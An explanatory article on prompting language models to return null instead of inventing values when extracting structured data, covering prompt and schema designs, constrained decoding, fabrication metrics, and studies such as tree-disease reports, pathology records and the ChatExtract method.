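# Prompting language models to leave a field empty instead of inventing expert data

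## What it means for a model to leave a field empty

Large language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next, are now commonly used to produce structured data. A chemist might give a model a stack of papers and ask for a table of measured properties, or a pharmacist might ask for the half-lives of fifty drugs without supplying any papers. The output is usually a table or a record in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that other software can read. Some of the requested facts will be missing from the papers or from what the model learned in training. The model can then abstain, by writing null, "NA" or "unknown" or by refusing outright, or it can fabricate, which means writing a specific value without any basis. Developers try to steer models toward abstention through the wording of the request (the prompt) and the output format.

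Take a materials table with four columns: compound, property, value and unit. Suppose a paper describes thin films of bismuth vanadate and remarks that their band gap, the energy that frees an electron to carry current, suits visible light. The paper never gives a number. The correct record is

`{"compound": "BiVO4", "property": "band gap", "value": null, "unit": null}`

A model may well write 2.4 and "eV" instead. This error is hard to catch because the unit fits and the number is close to the figure in the wider literature. The value may even be true of the compound in general. It is still a fabrication, because the table is supposed to record what this paper reports, and anyone who later averages the column will count a measurement that nobody made. A null means someone has to look the value up, but an invented 2.4 looks the same as the real entries around it.

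### With a document and without one

In extraction, the model fills the fields from a document it is given. A human annotator can read the same document and decide which fields should be empty, so every fabrication can be checked. But the model can still draw on its training, which is most likely where the 2.4 above came from. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, advises telling the model explicitly to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge.

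In closed-book recall, the model has no document and answers from training alone. Whether it should abstain depends on what it learned, which no annotator can look up. The model has to judge its own knowledge, and it can do this badly even when the prompt encourages caution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

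Several earlier studies cited in *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built from concepts that do not exist, found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make something up about it. It is also hard for testers to find verified answers about rare concepts in bulk. Made-up concepts avoid this problem because any concrete value a model gives for one must be fabricated. In the *PhantomBench* experiments, models behaved much the same on made-up concepts as on rare ones.

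### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns the statistics of a large body of text. They prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern, they derive that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once in that data, at least about a fifth of the model's birthday answers should be wrong. A chemical property that one laboratory measured once is similar, although patterns make chemical properties easier to infer than birthdays.

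The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and it does not make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never fabricates if it answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know". The second stage of their argument explains why later training does not simply teach that reply. Developers tune models with human ratings and compare them on benchmarks. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model that scores answers during tuning learns this preference.

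Benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gives partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that is 30% sure of 2.4 eV expects 0.3 points from writing it and 0 from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero. This is still true for a model with access to documents or search when it finds no answer there.

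Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold *t* in the question, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. A model with confidence *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the model that is 30% sure expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 from its guess. The argument proves that guessing pays under ordinary marking. It does not measure how much of the fabrication in deployed models comes from that marking, and raising the price of errors in benchmarks is in any case out of reach for someone who has a table to fill this week.

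### Six designs for the prompt and the format

What that person can change is the request. The common designs, ordered by how little they leave to the model's own judgement, are these:

1. Permission to say "I don't know". The prompt contains a sentence that allows the model to admit uncertainty, without fixing where or how.
2. An instruction to return null. The prompt names the condition and the exact entry: if the source does not state the value, write null.
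3. An escape value in the schema. The formal description of the output lists null, or a phrase such as "insufficient evidence", among the entries that a field may hold.
4. A separate answer-or-abstain field. The model records a decision, "answer" or "abstain", next to the value, and software can discard any value that accompanies "abstain".
5. Follow-up questions. Once the model has proposed a value, a further prompt asks whether the text really contains it and leaves room for a no.
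6. A required quotation. The model must copy out the passage that supports the value, and a program can search the document for that passage and delete the value if the search fails.

The designs are ordered by mechanism, which may not match their measured effect. Only the quotation allows a check that doesn't depend on the model, but that check needs a document to search, so it can't be used for closed-book recall. The designs can also be combined, though some combinations fail. For example, an instruction to write null has no effect if the format forbids null.

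### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema formally describes the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. For the materials table, it could declare compound, property and unit as text and value as a number. It could also mark all four fields as required, which means the model may not leave them out. A closed-vocabulary field, or "enum", accepts only entries from a fixed list, such as the seven crystal systems.

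Software can enforce a schema while the model writes. A model produces its output in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Constrained decoding intervenes before the draw. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses a schema with a single required field, "value", of type number, and the procedure runs as follows:

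1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid.
2. At the start, the grammar allows only tokens that open the record, such as a curly brace.
3. After each token the software works out afresh what may come next. Once the output reads `{"val`, for instance, another opening brace is no longer valid.
4. The software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, and the draw takes place among the rest.

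Under the same schema, once the output reads `{"value":`, the next visible character must be a digit or a minus sign, because it has to begin a number. The software blocks null because it begins with an *n*. Suppose the model had put 80% of its probability on null, 12% on a token that begins with 2 and 8% on one that begins with 3. With null blocked, the software scales the remaining 20% up to 100%, which gives the 2 a probability of 60% and the 3 a probability of 40%. The model then writes a number even though null was by far its most likely output, and the finished record doesn't show this.

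A model can still abstain in a required text field by entering an empty string or "not stated". For required number fields, true-or-false fields and closed-vocabulary fields without a value for missing data, the mechanism removes the option to abstain, regardless of the prompt. Experiments are needed to show how often required fields lead to fabrication in practice.

A valid format doesn't guarantee correct content. OpenAI reported in 2024 that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched complex schemas 100% of the time with constrained decoding and 93% of the time with training alone. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored under 40%. These figures measure only whether the output fit the schema, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values could still be wrong. For example, a fabricated band gap of 2.4 would pass a schema check, as would "cubic" for a paper that never mentions a crystal system.

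OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model depart from the schema when it declines an unsafe request. OpenAI's interface returns the refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic lets the refusal message override the schema. Neither mechanism covers the case where a model lacks a fact. The model has to indicate that within the schema, so the developer has to provide a way to do that in advance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

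OpenAI's current guide to Structured Outputs requires developers to mark every field as required. Developers can make a field optional in effect by permitting two types, such as text or null. The guide's example is a temperature unit that may be "F", "C" or null, but its list of permitted entries contains only the two letters. The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both the type and the list, so developers who copy the example would do well to add null to the list. OpenAI also warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a set sentence in that case. This instruction covers input that doesn't fit the schema at all, but is less helpful for the more common problem of a suitable paper that lacks one number.

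OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends separating required from optional fields and gives a sample prompt for contracts. The party's name must be text, while jurisdiction, effective date and a summary of the termination clause may be null. The prompt tells the model to set absent fields to null "rather than guessing", and then to scan the source again for anything it missed. The second scan guards against leaving a field null when the source contains the answer.

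Later guidance is less detailed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* asks developers to define what the model should do when evidence is missing, and cautions that absence of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". This matters for true-or-false fields, where "the paper does not mention toxicity" easily turns into "not toxic". The guide also recommends that developers define the schema in Structured Outputs instead of describing it in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no advice on null or missing fields. It does note that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, which helps in conversation but is of little use in a batch job with nobody there to answer.

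Anthropic introduced its own version of the feature in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) and made it generally available in February 2026. Unlike OpenAI, it allows truly optional fields, which the model may omit. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request may contain at most 24 optional fields and at most 16 fields with more than one permitted type. Every "text or null" field counts toward the second limit, so a record with twenty nullable columns exceeds it. For developers who hit these limits, Anthropic suggests making fields required where possible, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. This advice is meant to reduce computation, but in an extraction task it encourages developers to use fields that can't be null. Developers can instead keep a text field required and accept "not stated" as an entry, or split the record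 over several requests.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how easily a schema can require information that the input lacks. The input is a single line with an invoice number, a date and a total of $500. The schema requires a customer name, as text, but the line doesn't name a customer. Anthropic doesn't show an output for this example, so readers can't tell what a model would write in that field.

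Anthropic's system always outputs required fields before optional ones, so a developer who wants the model to copy the supporting passage before it gives a value should make both fields required and put the quotation first. Anthropic's built-in citation feature does not work with JSON output, so the quotation has to be an ordinary text field, and the developer has to write the check that compares it with the document.

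Outside of schemas, Anthropic recommends giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know", asking for word-for-word quotations first when a document is longer than 20,000 tokens, and having the model withdraw any claim for which it finds no supporting quotation. The company writes that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information". OpenAI attributes its GPT-5.2 advice to internal testing and customer feedback, and encourages developers to run their own evaluations. The advice is sensible and may well work, but neither company gives figures to support it, including how often its models invent values with and without the instruction, or how many correct values they omit because of it.

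### Four measures

Measuring both kinds of failure takes more than one number. Suppose a system fills 100 cells from a set of papers. The papers state a value for 60 of the cells and give none for the other 40.

| | Correct value | Wrong or invented value | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cells with a true value | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 empty cells | – | 4 | 36 |

The fabrication rate is the share of cells that should be empty in which the model wrote a value:

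fabrication rate = values in empty cells ÷ all empty cells = 4 ÷ 40 = 10%

Over-abstention is abstaining where the model could have given the correct value. In extraction the usual simplification is that a model could have read any value that the paper states:

over-abstention rate = nulls in cells with a true value ÷ all cells with a true value = 6 ÷ 60 = 10%

Coverage is the share of requests for which the model gives a value, right or wrong:

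coverage = all values given ÷ all cells = (48 + 6 + 4) ÷ 100 = 58%

Selective accuracy is the share of given values that are correct, leaving abstentions out:

selective accuracy = correct values ÷ all values given = 48 ÷ 58 ≈ 83%

The six wrong values in the first row, which may be misread numbers, count toward neither the fabrication rate nor the over-abstention rate. They affect only selective accuracy, which counts them together with the four invented values. Someone who wants to know whether a prompt stops a model from inventing data therefore needs the fabrication rate.

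Each measure is also easy to game when used alone. A system that writes null everywhere has a fabrication rate of zero but an over-abstention rate of 100%. Suppose a second system gives the same 54 values in the first row but never abstains, and two of its six extra guesses there are right. It has 50 correct values against the original 48, so it ranks higher if only correct values count, even though its fabrication rate is 100% and half of the values it wrote are false. Benchmarks differ in how they score a correctly empty cell, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

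For closed-book recall, the two rows of the table are harder to separate because the correct row depends on what knowledge the model has. An experimenter can ask about nonexistent concepts to get cells that should certainly be empty. To measure over-abstention, the experimenter can rerun the same questions with abstention forbidden and count how many nulls become correct answers.

Selective accuracy and coverage also depend on how many cells were empty to begin with. Suppose the system behaves exactly as above but gets a sparser table, with 10 true values and 90 empty cells. It gets 8 of the 10 values right, gets 1 wrong and returns null for 1, and it invents values for 9 of the 90 empty cells. The fabrication rate is still 10%, but selective accuracy drops from 83% to 44%, because only 8 of the 18 values in the finished table are correct.

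## An instruction to write "NA": plant disease reports and medical records

An instruction to write null or "NA" takes only one sentence in the prompt. Gougherty and Clipp (2024), in *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, tried this on reports of tree diseases. The model copied infection rates almost perfectly, but it also wrote a rate for most of the reports that had none.

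### One hundred reports of tree disease

Plant pathologists publish short notes, called first reports, when a disease turns up on a new host or in a new region. Gougherty and Clipp, of the US Forest Service, gave 100 of these notes, each about as long as an abstract, to text-bison-001, a Google text generator. The prompt asked for the pathogen, host, incidence (the percentage of hosts infected), year, location, country, latitude and longitude. It also included the instruction "If any of the information is not included in the abstract, use NA." The model returned its table as plain text, with no schema, so it could write NA in any field. Clipp, who had not worked with these data before, filled in the same table by hand, and Gougherty checked the disagreements.

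The model needed about 5 minutes and Clipp 268. The two agreed on every country the model named, on 98.1% of the pathogens and on 91.7% of the hosts. For incidence, the overall accuracy was only 23.8%:

| | Same value as the reviewer | Another value | NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found a value | 25 | 1 | – |
| Reviewer wrote NA | – | 95 | 10 |

Another 15 entries were missing from the model's table, mostly because the model had overlooked a host or location, and one entry was extra. That makes 147 entries in all, more than the number of reports, because a report with several hosts or locations took several rows.

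The 23.8% accuracy figure combines good results on reports that gave an incidence with poor results on reports that did not. Where a report gave an incidence, the model matched the reviewer in 25 of 26 cases, as the top row of the table shows. For the 105 reports that gave none, the model wrote a number in 95 cases, a fabrication rate of about 90%. In 53 of those cases, the number was 100%. The finished column therefore contained about 120 percentages, of which 25 were right. The model also entered a year in all 11 cells of the year column that should have been empty.

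Gougherty and Clipp could not tell how the model arrived at 100%. The wording of the question may have contributed. "What percentage of hosts were infected by the pathogen?" implies that there is a percentage, and if every tree in a report is diseased, 100% is correct for those trees. It is not a usable incidence, though, because nobody counted the healthy trees nearby. The experiment also did not test the prompt without the NA sentence, so it shows that the sentence was not enough, but not whether it helped at all.

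### When a filled gap is useful

Of the 100 reports, 34 gave coordinates. The model should have written NA for the others, but it supplied coordinates for 70 locations. Gougherty and Clipp did not expect this but welcomed it, because coordinates let ecologists look up the climate and land use of a site. The model placed 69 of the 70 locations in the correct country and the other about 5 km across the border. Three points lay in water, up to 5.2 km from the shore.

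Under the prompt's literal wording, these 70 entries are as wrong as the invented percentages. But if a report names the place where the disease was found, anyone with a gazetteer can derive and check the coordinates. If nobody counted the healthy trees, the incidence can't be calculated from the report or looked up elsewhere. A filled gap is a reasonable inference when the document supplies the premises and a known rule or reference leads from them to the value, and a guess when the premises are missing.

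Even a reasonable inference can mislead in a column of reported values, because readers can't tell which coordinates came from a field worker's instrument and which came from the model, and the model's are of unknown precision. Being in the right country is a weak test of a coordinate's accuracy. Even when a report printed the coordinates, the model often made mistakes converting them to decimal degrees. For 16 locations with what Gougherty and Clipp called minor mismatches, the latitude was off by 0.14 degrees on average, or about 15 km. In mountains, an error that large can put a tree in a different climate. A safer table would have one column for reported coordinates, which may be empty, and another for estimated ones.

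Some entries look like inferences but are unsupported. One report described a pathogen as "alder yellows phytoplasma", and the model wrote "Candidatus Phytoplasma alni". That name follows the pattern of related species, such as the one named after the elm, but Gougherty and Clipp did not find it in the report or elsewhere in the literature.

Models also fill gaps with real information about something else. One report gave two sets of coordinates for tree disease surveys but none for the first record of the disease. Clipp wrote NA, but the model entered the survey coordinates and converted them incorrectly, which put two Australian points east of Japan.

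In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025), reviewers at the UK Health Security Agency accepted an entry for information missing from an article if the model had inferred it correctly or had said that it was unavailable. They rejected entries that presented incorrect data from another part of the article, and they always rejected invented data. For example, the model could classify a study as ecological if a human reviewer would do so, even if the article never used the word. This rule suits a descriptive field like study design but is riskier for a measured number, such as a band gap that a paper never gave.

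### A patient from a blank page

Extracting data from medical records can require inference. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, used GPT-3.5 to find the stage of lung cancers in pathology reports. Some reports give only the size of the tumour and the state of the lymph nodes, from which a doctor derives the stage using a published manual. They therefore prompted the model to give the value stated in the report and the value estimated with the manual separately, along with its certainty and evidence, so that readers could spot bad inferences. In one case the model gave a tumour size of 10 cm as evidence for category T2, but the manual puts tumours over 7 cm in T3.

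The prompt also listed "Unknown" as a permitted answer and told the model to choose it when there was no evidence for an estimate. Huang and colleagues added this instruction together with a request for a comment field, and accuracy on their 78 development reports rose from 85.4% to 86.5%. If all four attributes of every report counted, that is a gain of three or four answers out of 312. Before-and-after figures for this kind of instruction are rare, but this one combines the effects of two changes and measures accuracy rather than fabrication.

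On the main test set of 774 reports, GPT-3.5 reached an average accuracy of 89%. This is a selective accuracy on cells that had an answer, because Huang and colleagues had removed reports that were nearly empty, badly scanned or missing their form, and they left uncertain values out of the accuracy calculation. In those cells, the model returned "unknown" or nothing for only 77 of 3,027 values that the experts had supplied (2.5%).

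They examined the removed reports separately. When a report was blank, the model received only the instructions and usually made up a patient. With the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, it repeatedly produced the same fabricated case. Nearly blank and poorly scanned pages led to variations on that case, although the model sometimes correctly answered "unknown". Among 15 files missing the report form, it wrote "unknown" for 5 and returned the fabricated patient for the other 10.

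Huang and colleagues note that the repetition makes this error detectable. A developer could run the prompt once on an empty page, save the output, and flag any later record that matches it. A simpler safeguard is for software to check that a document contains text before sending it to the model.

The two experiments tested text-bison-001 and GPT-3.5, both models from 2023, so their fabrication rates do not show how often current models invent data. Later studies of data extraction report far fewer inventions, but most count them in ways that make comparison difficult.

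### Few fabrications among many errors

Systematic reviews, which pool the results of all studies on a question, depend on people who copy data from papers into tables. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, published in April 2026, Oami, Okada and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on this task. They ran the models in May and June 2024. From 36 studies of sepsis treatments, each model filled 504 cells with background information, such as study design, and 208 with outcomes, such as deaths.

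Oami and colleagues compared three prompts. The first was a plain request. The second put "Let's think step by step" in front of it, and the third asked the model afterwards to find problems in its answer and improve it. Human reviewers sorted the errors by type. Added up over the three models, the first of three sessions produced these counts, each out of 2,136 cells:

| Prompt | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
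|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 298 | 81 | 19 | 17 |
| Step by step | 327 | 79 | 21 | 15 |
| Review of own answer | 277 | 72 | 9 | 17 |

"Missing" means the paper contained the information but the model didn't extract it. "Incorrect" covers data from the wrong patient group, outcome or time point. The self-review roughly halved the fabrications, but nearly all of the reduction came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose invented background entries fell from 11 to 1. These counts are small and come from a single session, so they could easily change in another. Self-review also took longer, increasing ChatGPT-4o's time per article for background data from 40 to 98 seconds.

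Oami and colleagues conclude that fabricated outputs were relatively uncommon, because they accounted for about 5% of all errors with the plain request. The fabrication rate can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many cells should have been empty. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro invented 11 background entries, which would mean it filled 5% of the cells that should have been empty if there were 220 of them among the 504, but half if there were only 22.

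The fabricated share of errors also depends on how many other mistakes a model makes. When Claude 3 Sonnet extracted outcomes, it fabricated two values with the plain request and two with the self-review, while its missing values rose from 26 to 41. The fabricated share of its errors therefore fell from 6.5% to 4.3%, even though it fabricated just as many values. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest share for outcomes under the plain request, 0.7%, largely because it missed 136 values.

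Under these definitions, a model can fill a cell that should be empty and have the error counted as "incorrect" rather than "fabricated". Suppose a table asks for deaths within 28 days and a paper reports only deaths within 90 days. If the model enters the 90-day figure, the error counts as a wrong time point.

The British public health study also leaves unclear how often the model abstained when it should have. Simmons and colleagues built a pipeline around Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The pipeline splits each article into passages, retrieves those most relevant to a question and has the model answer from them. Reviewers checked 173 fields from 24 articles of many designs and judged 68% of the entries acceptable. They found two hallucinations (1.2% of all fields) and eight missing entries. They classed six more fields as "not stated in article", a category that includes both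 correct inferences and correct abstentions, so the abstentions can't be counted separately.

The prompt about participants told the model to describe any relevant subgroups, and the model sometimes inferred subgroups where the study had none. When asked for the study period, it sometimes returned the dates when the journal received or accepted the manuscript. Both requests implied that an answer existed, as the question about infected hosts had.

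### Asking again about an empty field

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, did count the empty fields. They drew samples of trials from a review of therapy for insomnia and compared GPT-4o's tables with those of human reviewers. They report specificity, the share of fields left empty by the humans that the model also left empty. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share that the model filled, which comes close to a fabrication rate. Some of those entries may be real information that the human reviewers overlooked or chose not to record. The four methods in the table use the same model:

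| Method | Correct values, of fields that had one | Empty fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all fields at once | 73.5% | 29.6% |
| Then extract again every field that got a value | 70.8% | 23.9% |
| Check the fields that got no value, then extract again | 71.4% | 39.7% |
| Ask in groups of four, then ask again for each field without a value | 72.8% | 97.2% |

The last method was meant to reduce hallucinations by asking for less at a time, but it filled nearly every empty field and found no more correct values than the single request. GPT-4o had at first abstained on many of these fields, then supplied a value when the system asked again. Rechecking the fields that already had a value correctly emptied a few of them. Any second scan for missed data, including the one OpenAI recommends, carries the same risk if the prompt pushes the model to give a value instead of leaving room for it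 to answer "no".

Kataoka and colleagues also tried the first and last methods on ten psoriasis trials with few missing values, and the ranking reversed. Asking again reached 96.3% accuracy, against 84.4% for the single request. A team that tested only on data this complete would choose asking again, which fills 97% of the empty fields.

OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3 did better than GPT-4o under the same prompts. On five more recent insomnia trials, o3 filled about 23% of the empty fields, while GPT-4o filled about 40%.

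Repetition had a similar, smaller effect in a study of fisheries management. Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, posed 11 questions about each of 33 papers, and human readers found no answer in 26% of the 363 cases. The prompt clearly told GPT-4 Turbo to indicate when it found nothing relevant, but the model still answered in more than half of the cases where the humans found no answer (15% of all cases). Running the model three times and merging the answers raised this to nearly three quarters (19% of all cases), but reduced the answers it missed from 21% to 15% of all cases. Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting data from papers, answered all but one of the 363 questions.

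Hardly any of this was invention of the kind seen with the blank pathology reports. The systems also returned supporting passages, and nearly all of these were in the papers, but they didn't answer the question. For example, the human readers recorded no answer for how a community in Solomon Islands monitors its fishery, but Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images, which sound more like the researchers' methods than the villagers'.

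Their judgement was not always right either. Spillias and colleagues re-examined 56 doubtful cases and found the model's answer appropriate in 28, often with more detail than the human one. They consider missed answers worse than surplus ones, because a reader can discard the surplus later. That is reasonable for paragraphs that someone will read anyway, but a column of numbers may go straight into a calculation without anyone checking it.

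### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are much more accurate. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models with an expert's prompt on 18 papers about how strongly calcium binds to a heart muscle protein. GPT-5.5 returned 95.7% of the expected values and conditions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the GPT-5 Pro series outperformed human reviewers at data extraction.

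Outright invention also seems to have become rare, at least in the larger models. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, an August 2026 study of cancer papers, examined what models added to the experts' long answers. GPT-5 made 62 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 51, all supported by the papers. The smaller GPT-5 Nano had 7 hallucinations or distortions among 69 additions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2 among 64. These additions were in written explanations, though, not in cells that should have stayed empty.

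The studies closest to the task do not measure those cells separately. Romanov and colleagues scored the models only on values in the reference table. They marked every field of an entry wrong if a model failed to find the binding strength, so abstaining could not raise a model's score. The models also returned between 1.9 and 3.6 extra rows for every expected one. These rows held real data from the papers, but the data didn't answer the question, much like the survey coordinates in the tree disease table.

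Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight papers about knee surgery. Both models were fully correct in 82% of the fields, and most of the errors were omitted details. The researchers rightly counted a correct "not reported" as a correct answer, but they don't report how many fields called for that answer or how many of those the models filled in anyway. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, published in October 2026, puts direct measurement of hallucination outside its scope.

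The closest figure comes from *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* (2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic breast cancer reports. The model wrongly reported a field as present in 21 of all 864 cases (2.4%), typically because the text was vague. The rate among absent fields alone must be higher.

Romanov and colleagues came across a milder version of the blank report problem in a second experiment, where models checked ten articles on lab-grown brain tissue against 23 reporting criteria. One article was a concept paper, which is unsuitable for such a check, and only Opus 4.7 pointed this out unprompted.

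The same experiment suggests a way to find doubtful entries. Each model answered every criterion five times. When all five answers agreed, they matched the human reviewers in 93.2% of cases, but the match rate fell to 65.0% when the answers split four to one. A developer can send the split cases to a person. But agreement between runs of one model doesn't prove that a value exists, since GPT-3.5 gave the same invented patient every time.

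## Follow-up questions that invite a "no": the ChatExtract method

When Kataoka and colleagues had GPT-4o look again at each field it had left empty, it filled nearly all of them. The ChatExtract method instead asks follow-up questions about values the model has already given, worded so that the model can easily answer "no". Polak and Morgan (2024) developed the method in *Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models* to build databases of material properties. Each record is a triplet of material, value and unit.

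### The workflow, prompt by prompt

Polak and Morgan mainly tested the method on the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Software strips the formatting from the papers and splits them into sentences. The steps are then as follows:

1. Relevance filter. The model reads a single sentence and answers whether it gives a value and unit for the bulk modulus. Even in papers found by a keyword search, only about one sentence in a hundred is relevant.
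2. Added context. If the answer is yes, the software puts the paper's title and the preceding sentence in front of the sentence, because the material's name is often there. These three pieces form the passage.
3. One value or several. The model answers whether the passage contains more than one value of the property.
4. Questions for a single value. The model gives the value, the unit and the material in three separate answers. Each question allows for missing data. A sample prompt for temperatures, for example, includes the sentence "If the value is not present type 'None'." A negative answer to any of the questions discards the passage.
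5. A table for several values. The model lists all the triplets in a table, again with permission to report missing data.
6. Follow-up questions about the table. For each field, the software asks whether the entry is really in the passage and belongs with the rest of its row. It also suggests that the table may contain mistakes. The model may answer only "Yes" or "No", and any "No" discards the passage.

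All the questions about a passage are part of one conversation, so the model can see its earlier answers. The software still repeats the passage in every prompt, because the model tends to lose track of details as a conversation grows. The strict answer format lets a program act on the reply without interpreting a full sentence. Passages with a single value skip step 6 because models rarely made mistakes on them.

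Take an invented paper called "Elastic properties of two titanium alloys". One sentence in it reads: "Alloy A has a bulk modulus of 110 GPa, and alloy B has a Young's modulus of 95 GPa." Young's modulus measures resistance to stretching and has the same unit. The sentence passes the relevance filter, since it does give a bulk modulus. Suppose the model then sees two numbers in GPa, answers that there are several values, and writes this table:

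| Material | Bulk modulus | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy A | 110 | GPa |
| Alloy B | 95 | GPa |

The number 95 is in the text, but not as a bulk modulus, so that entry is a fabrication. The model confirms each entry for alloy A. The software then warns that the table may be wrong and asks whether 95 is the bulk modulus of alloy B according to the passage. The model rereads the sentence and answers "No". This keeps the false value out of the database, but the rule discards the whole passage, so the correct value for alloy A is lost too.

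### What the follow-up questions removed

Polak and Morgan chose the bulk modulus because papers often report it next to similar quantities and pressures in the same unit. They labelled sentences by hand until they had 100 that contained data, and 179 triplets in total. By then they had also labelled 9,164 irrelevant sentences. They kept the 1,912 of these that contained a number, because the models never returned data from a sentence without one.

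They then ran the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with and without the follow-up questions of step 6. The relevance filter and the permission to report missing data stayed in place. Precision is the share of extracted triplets that are correct, which is the same as selective accuracy. Recall is the share of the 179 true triplets that the system found. The counts in the last two columns are approximate and follow from these percentages:

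| Model | Follow-up questions | Precision | Recall | Correct entries | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 90.8% | 87.7% | 157 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | No | 42.7% | 98.9% | 177 | 238 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 70.1% | 65.4% | 117 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 26.5% | 78.2% | 140 | 388 |

With follow-up questions, for example, GPT-4 extracted 157 correct entries (87.7% of 179). These make up 90.8% of its output, so the output has about 173 entries, of which about 16 are false. The questions therefore removed about 222 false entries from GPT-4's output, but also 20 correct ones. For GPT-3.5, they removed about 338 false entries and 23 correct ones.

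### Why empty passages dominate precision

Without follow-up questions, GPT-4 produced only about one false entry from the passages that contained data, where its precision was 100% for single values and 99.2% for multiple values. The other 237 or so false entries came from the 1,912 passages without relevant data.

Without follow-up questions, the model produced about 12 false entries per 100 empty passages. At most about 12% of empty passages therefore led to a fabrication, or fewer if some produced several entries. Because the test had 19 empty passages for every passage with data, the false entries outnumbered the correct ones. With follow-up questions, the number of false entries fell to about 0.8 per 100 empty passages.

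If the test had included only 100 empty passages and GPT-4 had behaved the same way, it would have produced about 12 false entries from them without follow-up questions and about one with them. Its precision would have been about 93% without the questions and above 99% with them, and a tester might have decided that the questions weren't worth the extra effort.

Two versions of the paper show a similar effect. In the first, Polak and Morgan (2023) calculated precision only on passages that contained data, and GPT-3.5 reached 98.5%. The published test added passages without data, and the same version of the model reached 70.1%. The set of sentences also changed, so the comparison is not exact, but the added passages probably explain most of the drop.

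Anyone who runs such a system on whole papers should therefore test it on a realistic share of empty passages.

Polak and Morgan describe the false entries as hallucinated data. The models returned nothing from sentences without numbers, so many of these entries were probably real numbers attached to the wrong property, like the 95 GPa in the example. The database ends up with a false entry either way, but the type of error affects which safeguards work. Checking that a number occurs in the passage would not catch this error, but asking the model in a follow-up question whether the number is the value of this property for this material can.

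### Correct values lost to a "no"

The follow-up questions lowered GPT-4's recall from 98.9% to 87.7%. All of the loss came from passages with several values, where recall fell from 98.4% to 82.7%. Because any "No" discards the passage, larger tables are more likely to be lost. A table with two rows has six fields. If the model answered "No" to 2% of questions about correct fields, independently each time, about 11% of correct two-row tables would be lost.

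Polak and Morgan also tested GPT-3.5 with a new conversation for each question. Recall fell further, from 65.4% to 54.7%, while precision stayed at 70%. The model missed about 19 more correct entries and returned only about 8 fewer false ones. They explain that it rejected too many correct triplets without a shared conversation to connect the questions. They did not repeat this test with GPT-4, to save time and money.

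The experiment removed all the follow-up questions at once, so it can't show whether suggesting a mistake matters or whether a neutral second question would work as well. Polak and Morgan believe the suggestion is important, which is plausible because a model that has just written a table may otherwise tend to confirm it. They also never removed the "None" option, so its effect is unknown.

Losing 20 correct values to avoid 222 false ones is worthwhile for a database that nobody will check by hand. If a person will review the output anyway, the software could instead mark the doubtful passages and keep the correct values they contain.

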